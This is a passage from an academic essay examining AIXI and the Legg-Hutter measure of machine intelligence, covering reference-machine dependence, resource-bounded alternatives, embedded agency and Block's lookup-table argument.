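In 2009 Hutter expected AIXI to be essentially independent of the reference machine, though nobody had proved it. He ranked the question last in importance among his open problems. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that his expectation was wrong by proving that AIXI cannot have an invariance theorem.

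The reason is that AIXI acts as well as predicts. A predictor sees the next bit regardless of what it predicted, so the evidence gradually corrects a bad prior. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if its prior makes an action look terrible, it may never try that action and never get the evidence to correct the prior.

Leike and Hutter's main construction starts with any computable policy, even a bad one. They imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it, a punishment they call "hell". They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment most of the weight and leaves a little for all the others. While the agent obeys, it observes exactly what it would expect without the threat, so its observations never lower the weight of the threatening environment.

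Suppose the agent's total future reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the threatening environment has a weight of about 0.9901. An agent that disobeys gets nothing there and at most 1 in any other environment, so disobeying is worth at most 0.0099. Obeying is worth whatever the policy would normally be expected to earn. AIXI will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so. Leike and Hutter call a prior weighted this way the dogmatic prior.

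AIXI can do worse than random guessing. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the favoured policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI will still follow that policy. The exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward, which "no threat of hell can deter".

They also constructed an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime. The machine that defines this prior treats the start of each program as a random code that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Every code has the same weight, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does, and all policies count as optimal. The machine is clearly artificial, because each of its programs is longer than the number of steps in the agent's life, and a longer life would require a different machine.

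### Is the score "entirely subjective"?

These constructions directly affect the intelligence score. Leike and Hutter use a version of the score that discounts later rewards and includes some extra environments. They first prove that AIXI built on one machine can get close to the lowest possible score on another. Later rewards count for so little that a look-up table of the worst possible agent's first actions scores almost as badly as that agent. The table is a computable policy, so a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow it.

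Changing only the machine used for scoring can also make AIXI score badly. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press the left button. Consider an environment that gives no reward forever after that first action, but the maximum reward forever after any other. If the scoring machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0, while every agent that starts differently scores close to 1. The same method also works on the 2007 version of the score, which includes environments that give a single reward of 1 for any first action except AIXI's.

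Leike and Hutter also prove that every computable policy, even "do nothing", gets almost the maximum score for some choice of machine. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

Their proofs do not fully support that conclusion. They show that for each computable agent, some machine gives it a high score, but not that two machines chosen in good faith would rank a typical pair of agents differently. Once someone has fixed a machine, the score is still exact, and everyone who uses that machine gets the same ranking. But anyone who defends the score as an objective measure needs a reason to prefer one machine to another, and the definition does not provide one.

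### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result seemed to avoid the problem because Pareto optimality does not depend on how much weight each environment has.

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property when the set includes all computable environments. If a rival did better than your policy somewhere and worse nowhere, the two would at some point choose different actions after the same history. But there is an environment that reproduces this history and then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes your policy's action, and nothing if it doesn't. This environment is computable because it only has to store a finite history and one action. Your policy does better than the rival there, so no such rival exists.

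An agent that does nothing is therefore Pareto optimal too. The set of environments is so broad that every foolish choice is the right one in some environment. Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish this agent from AIXI, but that doesn't mean the agent is as good as AIXI.

Hutter's other main guarantee covers only classes of environments in which some agent can learn to behave optimally. The example of the two unmarked doors shows that no agent can do this for the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter conclude that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain".

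### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Legg and Hutter defended their weights by appealing to Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal prediction*, concluded that Solomonoff's theory does not justify giving simpler hypotheses more weight. If that is right, the theory does not give their appeal a mathematical basis.

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg points out that a predictor needs only to give some weight to every computable hypothesis to succeed in the long run, whether or not the weights favour short programs. He also cites a theorem showing that the same family of predictors can be described without mentioning program length. It is therefore unclear what a preference for simplicity contributes to the guarantee of long-run success.

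A predictor that favours simple hypotheses learns faster in a simple world. A defender who relies on this assumes that the world is simple, which a justification of Occam's razor was supposed to give us reason to expect.

It also assumes a language. Hutter's list of open problems included a well-known puzzle about emeralds. One hypothesis is that all emeralds are green. Another is that those found until 2020 are green and those found later are blue. The first seems simpler, but if a language has the word "grue" for "green until 2020 and blue thereafter", the second hypothesis is just "all emeralds are grue" and the first takes longer to state. Sterkenburg makes the general point that any assignment of probabilities corresponds to some way of measuring description length. Preferring the shorter description therefore doesn't favor any hypothesis until someone has chosen a language.

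### The search for a natural machine

A natural reference machine would solve the problem. Hutter considered finding one the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

Müller's attempt started from the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the machine that prints a million coin tosses on command, while that machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one. Müller therefore imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine. After reading each bit, the machine in effect becomes another machine, one that would treat the remaining input as the original now will. If this random walk from machine to machine continued forever, it would presumably spend more time on natural machines, and the share of time spent on each one could measure how natural it is.

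Müller proved that no such stable shares exist for the set of all universal machines. He constructed an endless chain of machines, each of which turns into the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that starts at the beginning of the chain has at least a 28% chance of never returning there. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, but someone has to choose which set to use.

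Müller also gave a more general reason for pessimism. Suppose that strings describe the state of a gas, and one format lists the particles' positions first while another lists their velocities first. A program can convert either format into the other, and nothing in the theory of computation makes one of them correct. But a string that is simple in one format may be complex in the other. Müller concluded that, because of this ambiguity, every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail.

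This conclusion is an interpretation of his theorems rather than a theorem. It is convincing for any method that uses only relations among machines, because such a method has no information about what the strings describe. It does not rule out choosing a machine on other grounds, such as the physics of our world.

### Do reasonable languages differ only a little?

Another reply is that nobody would choose one of Leike and Hutter's rigged machines. Perhaps all reasonable languages give similar results, and one could exclude the others by requiring short translators in both directions. Leike and Hutter object that "short" has to be measured on some machine, so this test also depends on an arbitrary choice.

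Their figures suggest that the dogmatic prior is harder to exclude than the indifference prior. The requirement easily excludes the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because that prior's machine needs an extra bit for each step of the agent's life. With the threshold of 0.01 used above, the dogmatic prior's rigged machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction has to specify the ordinary machine, the threshold and the favoured policy, but it can also be short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing. A language can therefore be close to an ordinary one by this test and still make AIXI useless.

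Another possible restriction, which Leike and Hutter think natural, is to choose a symmetric prior under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half. This would fix one point on the scale without appealing to human interests, but it would not single out a machine.

### Can evidence or exploration correct a bad choice?

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that even these can be lengthened by putting existing knowledge, up to the whole of science, in front of the data. This is a strong reply for Solomonoff's ideal predictor. But nobody can run that predictor, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that computable approximations to it need not converge on the same predictions. Defenders who use approximations to get around incomputability therefore cannot also rely on the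 ideal predictor's convergence.

The reply does not help the intelligence score, because the score uses only the initial weights of the environments and never updates them on evidence.

It helps AIXI only partly. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but not those of policies it never tries. A record of an agent that disobeyed and was unharmed would refute the threat described above. But another machine could give high weight to a threat that starts tomorrow, which no record of the past can refute.

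A better response is to build an agent that explores more. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore devised in 2013, sometimes takes actions just to learn from them. Its average shortfall from the best achievable reward tends to zero on any reference machine. AIXI lacks this guarantee, but Leike and Hutter doubt that it is a good standard of optimality. BayesExp has to try actions it calculates are probably extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap it cannot escape, because every action is then equally bad and it has no shortfall.

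In one large class of environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent like AIXI does learn to behave optimally if it gives enough weight to the distant future. But requiring that no mistake be permanent is a substantial restriction, and it excludes any environment in which the agent can die.

### AIXI as a relative gold standard

Leike and Hutter call AIXI a "relative theory of intelligence", one that depends on the choice of machine, but say that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. Researchers continue to use it this way. For example, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extended AIXI to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. They start from a Solomonoff prior and hope that their ideal agents will set a gold standard for learning among several agents.

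Sterkenburg doubts that such a standard gives much guidance. There are infinitely many Solomonoff predictors, and the theory does not specify which one to approximate. Worse, any predictor that a computer can run counts as an approximation to the ideal under some choice of machine and limit on computation, so the instruction to approximate the ideal rules out none of them. Arguments for a particular machine might help, but Sterkenburg thinks they "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", meaning assumptions about what the world is like.

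His criticism matters most when someone uses AIXI to judge which of two real systems is closer to the ideal, because the answer may depend on the choice of machine. It matters less for results that hold on every machine, including the error bounds and the negative results. Those results can show what any ideal agent of this type must or cannot do. The theory can be fruitful, in Carnap's sense, even if the score does not give a unique ranking.

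### Does a suitable machine bring back a human standard?

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, acknowledge in their 2026 report that the choice of machine "may have impact beyond a theoretical nuisance". They suggest that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible "from interesting sources" and train an approximate universal predictor on it. They also describe choosing a different machine as a softer way of restricting the set of environments. This concession is significant because it makes the choice of reference machine a way of deciding which environments matter.

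Someone has to judge which sources are interesting. Choosing a machine on which the laws of physics have short programs would not fully avoid human preferences, even though scientists of another species might make the same choice. An environment in Legg and Hutter's sense also includes rewards, and physics does not determine whether an agent should earn them for curing a disease or for arranging pebbles in rows. For curing the disease to count for more, someone has to build that preference into the weights. Training on human writing would do so indirectly, because people write more about diseases than about rows of pebbles.

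Choosing a machine in this way would make it hard to maintain Legg and Hutter's claim that their score is "in no way anthropocentric". People would influence which tasks count, but their performance would not set the maximum score or a pass mark. A machine could still score far above any person, even on a scale built entirely around human concerns.

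## Can an agent with unlimited computation, standing outside its world, be a model of intelligence?

Even with a fixed programming language, AIXI differs from every real agent in two ways. It has unlimited computation, so before each action it can run every program that fits its experience and follow every possible future to the end. It also stands outside the world it predicts. It receives observations and rewards and sends out actions, but nothing in the environment can alter the process that chooses those actions.

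Some critics of AIXI think intelligence exists to deal with the very limits that AIXI lacks. If so, ignoring those limits is like ignoring friction in a study of brakes, which work only because of friction. The same assumption is reasonable for a block sliding down smooth ice, where it gives a nearly right answer.

### Intelligence as coping with scarcity

Wang holds this view and defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its surroundings with "insufficient knowledge and resources". Under these conditions, the system is finite, so it has to manage its own time and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. It is also open to tasks and information of any content, including information that contradicts what it already believes.

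AIXI starts with limited knowledge but has infinite computing resources. It also doesn't work in real time, because the environment stays paused until AIXI chooses an action.

For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers. In a stable environment, a fixed ability can be better than learning because it is simpler and uses fewer resources. In a chaotic environment, neither works. Intelligence has the advantage when the environment changes, but not too fast.

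An agent with a fixed set of reactions that happen to work in a great many environments would therefore get a high Legg-Hutter score, but Wang would not call it intelligent at all. He would, however, count a system as intelligent for adjusting sensibly to its experience even if it kept failing and so scored low. A published reply to him, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, as it does when people judge animals and human experts. This seems right, since few people would call a doctor brilliant for constantly revising treatments that never work.

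### Two measures of efficiency

Wang's definition doesn't come with a formula. Goertzel supplied one in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), where he changed the Legg-Hutter score in two steps. First he replaced the universal prior with whatever probabilities of environments and goals suit the purpose, because people and practical AI systems are partly specialised. Then he divided the agent's success by the computation it uses. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), in which Goertzel restates the idea, calls the result efficient pragmatic general intelligence. If we ignore time-scales and assume that the agent always uses the same amount of computation for a given goal in a given environment, the measure is

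$$\sum_{\mu,\,g} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g)\,\frac{V^{\pi}_{\mu,g}}{Q_{\mu,g}}$$

Here $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, $\gamma(g)$ is the weight of goal $g$, $V$ is the agent's expected success, and $Q$ is the computation it uses.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes two agents that always act identically, though one needs infinitely more computation to choose each action. Both get the same Legg-Hutter score, but Goertzel's measure ranks the agent that needs less computation higher.

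Chollet was concerned with a different kind of efficiency. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. In outline, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

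and the score is an average over the tasks. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett regards this definition as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's, since both rely on Kolmogorov complexity, as Bennett (2025) explains in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*

Suppose two programs play a card game equally well. The programmers of the first built in a winning strategy, while the second worked one out from fifty hands. The first gets the higher Legg-Hutter score because the second lost hands while learning. Chollet's measure favours the second, and most people would probably agree that it is more intelligent.

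However, this objection does not apply to unlimited computation, because the bottom of Chollet's fraction counts knowledge and experience but not computing time. The second program would score just as well if it had spent a year thinking about its fifty hands. AIXI needs very little experience. According to Genewein and colleagues, its prediction method makes the fewest mistakes of any, on average over all computable environments. Chollet's definition is therefore a reason to doubt the Legg-Hutter score, which gives credit for built-in knowledge, while Wang and Goertzel challenge AIXI's unlimited computation.

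### Does efficiency belong in the definition?

Legg and Hutter called the mention of limited resources in some definitions of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are unavoidable, every real agent already has them and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also don't usually judge intelligence relative to resources. They would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Legg and Hutter agreed that efficiency is a central goal of AI research but treated it as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation.

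Their argument is convincing against any measure that divides success by resources used. Suppose a careful planner succeeds 90% of the time and uses 1,000 units of computation per task, while a simple reflex succeeds 10% of the time and uses 10 units. The planner's ratio is 0.0009 and the reflex's is 0.01, so the reflex would count as about eleven times as intelligent, and a thermostat might score even higher.

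Wang replied that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied, and that people don't regard checking every possibility and picking the best as an intelligent way to solve a problem. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he traces the disagreement to the idea that intelligence means optimisation. Under that idea, a shortage of resources is merely undesirable.

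Legg and Hutter's claim that limits are superfluous is the weaker half of their argument. Limits determine which agents can exist, and the best of those agents need not look like a cut-down AIXI. A chess program that examined every line of play in order until its time ran out would play badly. Good programs judge positions they cannot analyse fully and ignore most of the possible moves. Genewein and colleagues observe that, in AI generally, giving brute-force search more computation fails on almost everything except toy problems, and progress comes from searching more efficiently.

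Wang cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality. A system has bounded optimality if it behaves as successfully as its information and computing resources allow. It is therefore measured against the best program for the same machine, not against AIXI.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) offers a related way to resolve the dispute. It defines generality as average performance over a range of tasks under a stated resource budget, and argues that calling a system general without stating the budget has no stable meaning. In the example above, the reflex wins with a budget of 100 units per task because the planner cannot finish, but the planner wins easily with 1,000 units. Neither of Legg and Hutter's objections applies to this definition, because a system gets no credit merely for using fewer resources, and a more powerful computer can still make it more capable. The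 drawback is that an agent no longer has a single score. Wang would probably not be satisfied either, since he considers scarcity part of what intelligence is. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) takes the same view as Wang, defining intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity" that never exists apart from finite energy, time and memory.

### AIXItl and the speed prior

Hutter answered the problem of unlimited computation with a computable agent called AIXItl. It searches all programs of up to *l* bits that output an action and an estimate of expected reward. It keeps only those for which it can find a proof, up to some maximum length, that the program never overestimates its expected reward. In each cycle, it runs each remaining program for up to *t* steps and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the same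 time and length limits that has such a proof.

Because of the last condition, AIXItl can miss an excellent program whose estimates cannot be proved valid. It is also extremely slow. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, which is less than 13 characters of text. If all of them met the conditions and each took only a millionth of a second, running them in turn to choose one action would take about three million times the age of the universe.

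AIXItl wouldn't satisfy Wang, who distinguishes insufficient resources from limited ones. A system with limited resources can still work if its designers give it only tasks it has the resources to handle. AIXItl is finite, but someone else sets its time limit, and it can't choose to think longer about one problem than another.

Another approach is to change the prior. The universal prior considers only the length of a program, so it favours a very short program even if that program takes longer than the age of the universe to run. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior also gives less weight to slow programs. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, Kt, follows the same principle and is easier to write down:

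$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $t(p)$ is the number of steps program $p$ takes, so each doubling of the running time adds as much to the total as one extra bit of length. A 10-bit program that needs about a million steps has a total of 30. A 20-bit program that needs 32 steps has a total of 25, so it counts as simpler despite being twice as long. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt can be calculated, because a program that runs too long can no longer give the lowest total. Legg and Hutter suggested both ideas as replacements for Kolmogorov complexity in a practical test, and said that counting time makes intuitive sense.

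These replacements also have drawbacks. The invariance theorem holds for Kt only if the machines can imitate each other without much loss of speed. More seriously, preferring fast programs adds an assumption about the world. Solomonoff's limit on total prediction error is a fixed number for each environment. With the speed prior, the limit also grows with the logarithm of the time needed to compute the sequence, so a world that follows simple laws but is slow to calculate becomes harder to learn. The speed prior makes the agent's choices computable, but Genewein and colleagues still describe such versions of AIXI as impractical.

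They add that some algorithms approach AIXI steadily as they get more computation, but for the brute-force versions, the computation needed for each equal step in intelligence grows very rapidly. More sophisticated approximations exist but have had little influence on modern AI.

### An agent missing from its own list of worlds

The second idealisation, AIXI's separation from the world, follows partly from the first. AIXI considers every computable environment, but it is not itself computable, so none of those environments contains it. It therefore cannot represent itself, or another agent of its kind, as part of the world.

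Wang argues more broadly that in this framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This is not quite right, because an environment can respond to everything the agent has done so far. In some environments, an agent can burn down a forest and must then do without it. However, an agent's actions cannot change the agent itself.

This can lead AIXI into mistakes about its own hardware. Suppose a button gives a reward of 0.1 but damages the agent's processor, so that all its later choices are random. Good choices would earn another 0.9, while random ones would earn 0.3. AIXI's formula assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, so even if it knows everything else about the environment, it values pressing the button at 1.0 and leaving it alone at 0.9. It presses the button and gets 0.4. AIXI could consider the hypothesis that the environment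 scrambles its actions after it presses the button, but nothing it has seen so far would support that.

The problem with equals is clearest in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, which Meulemans and colleagues use to motivate their theory. Two identical copies of an agent each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its twin as a fixed part of the environment will defect, because defecting gets it more points whatever the twin does. Both copies reason this way, so each gets 1 point when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

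Under causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, defecting is not a mistake, because you should choose the action with the best consequences and your choice has no effect on what your twin does. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. Your cooperation would be excellent evidence that your twin is cooperating too, so Meulemans and colleagues consider it rational to cooperate.

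Whichever theory is correct, AIXI's hypotheses don't include the one that would be most useful here, that the other player is making the same calculation. Solomonoff's error bound requires the true environment to have nonzero weight, so it doesn't apply. Two AIXI agents that played each other forever would have no guarantee of learning to predict each other.

### Bennett's interpreter argument

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) raises a different objection to separating the agent from the world. He writes a system's performance as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is the hardware or interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and $f_3$ is the environment, where the behaviour succeeds or fails. For example, a program might steer a robot by sending a 1 for left and a 0 for right. If someone swaps two wires, the same program drives the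 robot into a wall. Bennett concludes that claims about the intelligence of software alone are subjective, because they depend on an unstated interpreter. He calls the practice of judging software apart from its interpreter computational dualism, after Descartes's theory that an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland.

Bennett is right about programs, but the Legg-Hutter score applies to policies, not programs. The robot with swapped wires runs the same software as the original but has a different policy, so it gets a different score. Bennett's main evidence is a proof by Leike and Hutter that the choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave badly. But the reference machine only sets the weights of the environments, and it need not be related to the computer that runs the agent. Leike and Hutter's proof therefore shows a different dependence from the one the robot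 illustrates.

In his 2025 paper, Bennett instead defines intelligence as adaptability. A task consists of a body, an environment and a goal. System A is more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, and others as well. An AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. He intends the definition to cover how much data and energy a system needs to adapt.

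This definition needs no weights, but it leaves most pairs of systems unranked. If one robot can cook but not sew and another can sew but not cook, neither counts as more adaptable. The Legg-Hutter score would rank them, though the ranking might depend on the reference machine.

Bennett also proposes that an adaptable system should learn by choosing the "weakest" explanation that fits its experience, meaning the one that rules out the least. AIXI instead favours the shortest. Suppose two rules give the right results in every case seen so far, but one is compatible with 8 possible courses of behaviour and the other with 32. The second rule is weaker, so the system should adopt it, even if it takes longer to state. Bennett proved that the weakest rule is the most likely to work on a wider task if all tasks are equally likely. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he argues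 that weakness can also be calculated, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, because a physical body can make only a finite number of distinctions. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest rule instead of the simplest improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110% to 500%.

Those improvements are large, but they are on a small kind of problem. The proof also depends on a choice of vocabulary, much like the choice it was meant to avoid. Counting the behaviours that a rule allows, or treating all tasks as equally likely, requires a list of those behaviours or tasks, and the list depends on which distinctions the vocabulary makes possible. Bennett accepts that his optimality result holds for a fixed vocabulary. A single system's body may provide a natural vocabulary, but it is less clear which one to use when comparing two systems with different bodies, and a definition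 of machine intelligence is meant to allow such comparisons.

Bennett's case for treating the agent as part of the world doesn't depend on these details. His example is someone solving a mathematical problem with pen and paper, who does part of the thinking on the page. AIXI's formula can't represent this, because AIXI does all its calculation instantly and outside the world, and would never need to write anything down.

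### How far the repairs reach

One repair is to add worlds containing agents as powerful as AIXI to its list of possible worlds. But predicting an agent that is also predicting you can lead to paradox. For example, if a program asks a perfect predictor, "Am I more likely than not to print a 1?" and then does the opposite of the answer, no definite answer can be correct.

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein and colleagues found a way round this using a reflective oracle. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle determines whether a program will print a 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program consults the same oracle. When the true probability equals the given one, the oracle may answer at random. The contrary program then gets a random answer and prints a 1 half the time, which avoids the contradiction. An agent that uses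 a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain other agents using it, including agents like itself. This solves the problem of equals, but the agent is no more practical than before, because no computer can provide such an oracle.

A more obvious repair is for the agent to predict its own actions too, by applying the universal prior to a single sequence that contains both its actions and its observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, precisely states several commonly alleged failures of this version of AIXI and proves that they occur. One source of failure is that AIXI's actions come from an uncomputable process, so the combined sequence may not match any program on the list. If it doesn't, the usual guarantee of successful prediction is lost.

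Meulemans and colleagues combined the two repairs. Their agents consider whole universes, each of which describes the agent as well as everything around it, and use reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among them. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it can cooperate with its twin. This willingness doesn't have to be built in, because the universal prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. An agent that predicts its own later actions could also, in principle, foresee that the button in the earlier example would make it choose badly.

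Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a group of these agents will settle into a state where each one's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. This result is limited because the beliefs can be wrong about actions that nobody takes, as with the dogmatic prior. A group could therefore settle on mutual distrust and never find out that cooperation would have worked. The agents are also no more computable than AIXI. Still, the researchers see a resemblance to current AI systems, many of which start from a model trained to predict actions and observations together.

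### Which idealisations are harmless?

Assuming unlimited computation is harmless when the question is how much an agent can learn from its data. No real predictor can do better on average than the ideal one, if the average is taken using the ideal predictor's prior. The theory resembles thermodynamics, which limits the efficiency of any heat engine without explaining how to build one. Genewein and colleagues draw a similar comparison.

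Assuming unlimited computation causes problems when the question is how an agent manages to think. Attention, selective memory, rules of thumb and rough plans all save effort, and an agent with unlimited computation has no reason to use them. Nor would AIXI benefit from a method that solves a problem in seconds instead of centuries, though finding one can be a considerable intellectual achievement. If an environment rewarded AIXI for finding such a method, AIXI would succeed by going through all the possibilities, which real researchers cannot do.

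The comparison with friction also fails because real agents are never close to the conditions the theory assumes. Ice can be smooth enough for the frictionless answer to be almost right, but no computer will ever be big enough to make an exhaustive search through even 100-bit programs nearly feasible. The effects of limited computation are therefore too large to treat as a small correction to be added later.

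The assumption that the agent is separate from its world is less of a problem, because it is often nearly true. Someone forecasting the weather or solving a sudoku can safely ignore that they are part of the world. The assumption fails when something in the environment can damage the agent, alter it or predict what it will do. This is common for AI systems, since anyone with access to a model can edit it, copy it exactly and set thousands of copies to work together. Each copy's environment then consists largely of agents like itself, and the original AIXI is a poor guide even to what an ideal agent would do.

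## Does describing ideal behaviour explain intelligence?

If someone repaired AIXI so that its formula gave the best action in every situation, even for agents that are part of the world they predict, researchers would know what an ideally intelligent agent does. They might still not know what makes an agent intelligent, just as a page of correct answers doesn't show how to work them out.

### Marr's three levels

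David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision in the 1970s, distinguished three levels of description for a system that processes information. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses the example of sorting a list of names. The computational level specifies the task, which is to take names in any order and return them alphabetically. The algorithmic level specifies a procedure, such as repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, or sorting two halves of the list and merging them. The implementation level describes the physical system that carries out the procedure, such as a laptop or a person with a box of index cards. The name "computational" is confusing because that level leaves out how the computation works.

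AIXI belongs at the computational level. Its formula consists of sums and maxima, like a procedure, but nobody can carry it out. Hutter called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". He considers the theory complete because it supposedly leaves nothing to fill in, whereas Bayesian statistics, for example, leaves the user to choose a prior. Even if we ignore the choice of reference machine, that makes AIXI complete only as a specification of what to do, which it could be without explaining anything at the other two levels.

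Turing defined computation by analysing what a clerk does at each step, whereas Legg and Hutter started from what experts say intelligent individuals achieve. Turing's definition was therefore more closely connected with procedure. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) describes AIXI as the only formal description of AGI, which overlooks Goertzel's and Chollet's formulas. But it also acknowledges that the idea of general intelligence is based "much more loosely" on observing people than Turing's idea of computation was.

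### What an ideal can explain about people

A theory at the computational level can still explain a good deal. Psychologists who study perception often compare people with an ideal observer, a hypothetical perceiver that makes the best use of noisy information. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge they could see and feel. An ideal observer weights each sense in proportion to its reliability. Suppose the ridge looks 50 millimetres high but feels 56. The best estimate is 52 if vision is twice as reliable as touch, and 54 if touch is twice as reliable as vision. When Ernst and Banks made the picture noisier, people relied more on touch, by about the amount the theory predicted.

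John Anderson and Lael Schooler applied similar reasoning, known as rational analysis, to forgetting. In 1991 they found that the longer a word had been absent from newspaper headlines, the less likely it was to appear the next day. This likelihood fell over time in much the same way as people's memory for what they have learned. Forgetting therefore looks like a sensible way to keep the most useful information easy to recall, rather than a defect.

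Both theories explain why people behave as they do, as Marr wanted the computational level to do. People rely on touch when vision is poor because that gives better estimates. Neither theory explains how neurons combine the estimates from vision and touch or how memories fade. But each specifies a task and uses measurements of the relevant information, so experiments could refute its predictions.

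AIXI offers much less of this kind of explanation. Its task is to succeed at everything, and its prior comes from program lengths, not from measurements of any actual world. There is also no obvious reason why people should resemble it, since nothing has pushed any animal towards success in all computable environments. Evolution and practice can bring human perception close to the ideal for judging ridges because people and their ancestors have always had to judge shapes.

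### Block's look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that fitting a description of behaviour, however ideal, is not enough to make something intelligent. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others. He first improved a definition based on Turing's imitation game, then argued against it.

The original game depends on a human judge, who may be easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removed the judge and assumed, generously, that someone could define a "sensible" reply exactly. His improved definition of conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any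 series of remarks. He required only the capacity so that intelligent people who are paralysed or choose to act stupid would still qualify.

His argument against it has six steps:

1. In a conversation of limited length, people can type only a finite number of different things.
2. A large enough team could therefore, in principle, list every possible conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
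3. A simple machine could search the list for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and print the next line.
4. This machine could reply sensibly to anything, so it satisfies the definition.
5. The machine isn't intelligent, because it only retrieves replies that the team thought of.
6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence.

Most of the dispute is about step 5. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and supports this with a chess story. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly, but only because he copies each one's moves against the other, so his results are not evidence of his own ability. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing would still be trivial.

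Block calls his conclusion psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He would still count Martians who wrote good films and scientific papers as intelligent, even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He excludes the lookup table because it lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, though he admits he can't say exactly what this is. He thinks he doesn't need to, because we could see that a definition of life that included paper clips was wrong without having a better one.

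### How big would the table be?

Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and arbitrarily supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations.

A smaller version of Block's table would store only one reply to each possible remark, so only the judge's remarks would multiply the number of entries. It would need $10^{15}$ entries for the first remark and $10^{30}$ for the second. By the sixth, it would need $10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about $10^{80}$. Even after the first remark, it would be larger than the complete look-up table for chess endings with up to seven pieces, which covers more than 400 trillion positions, or about $4 \times 10^{14}$.

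The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed longer remarks, of up to 500 characters, built mainly from the 10,000 most common English words. He estimated that the judge could type more than $10^{367}$ different remarks at each turn, so 50 turns would require more than $10^{18{,}000}$ entries. The table would also have to store response times, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if the machine did not.

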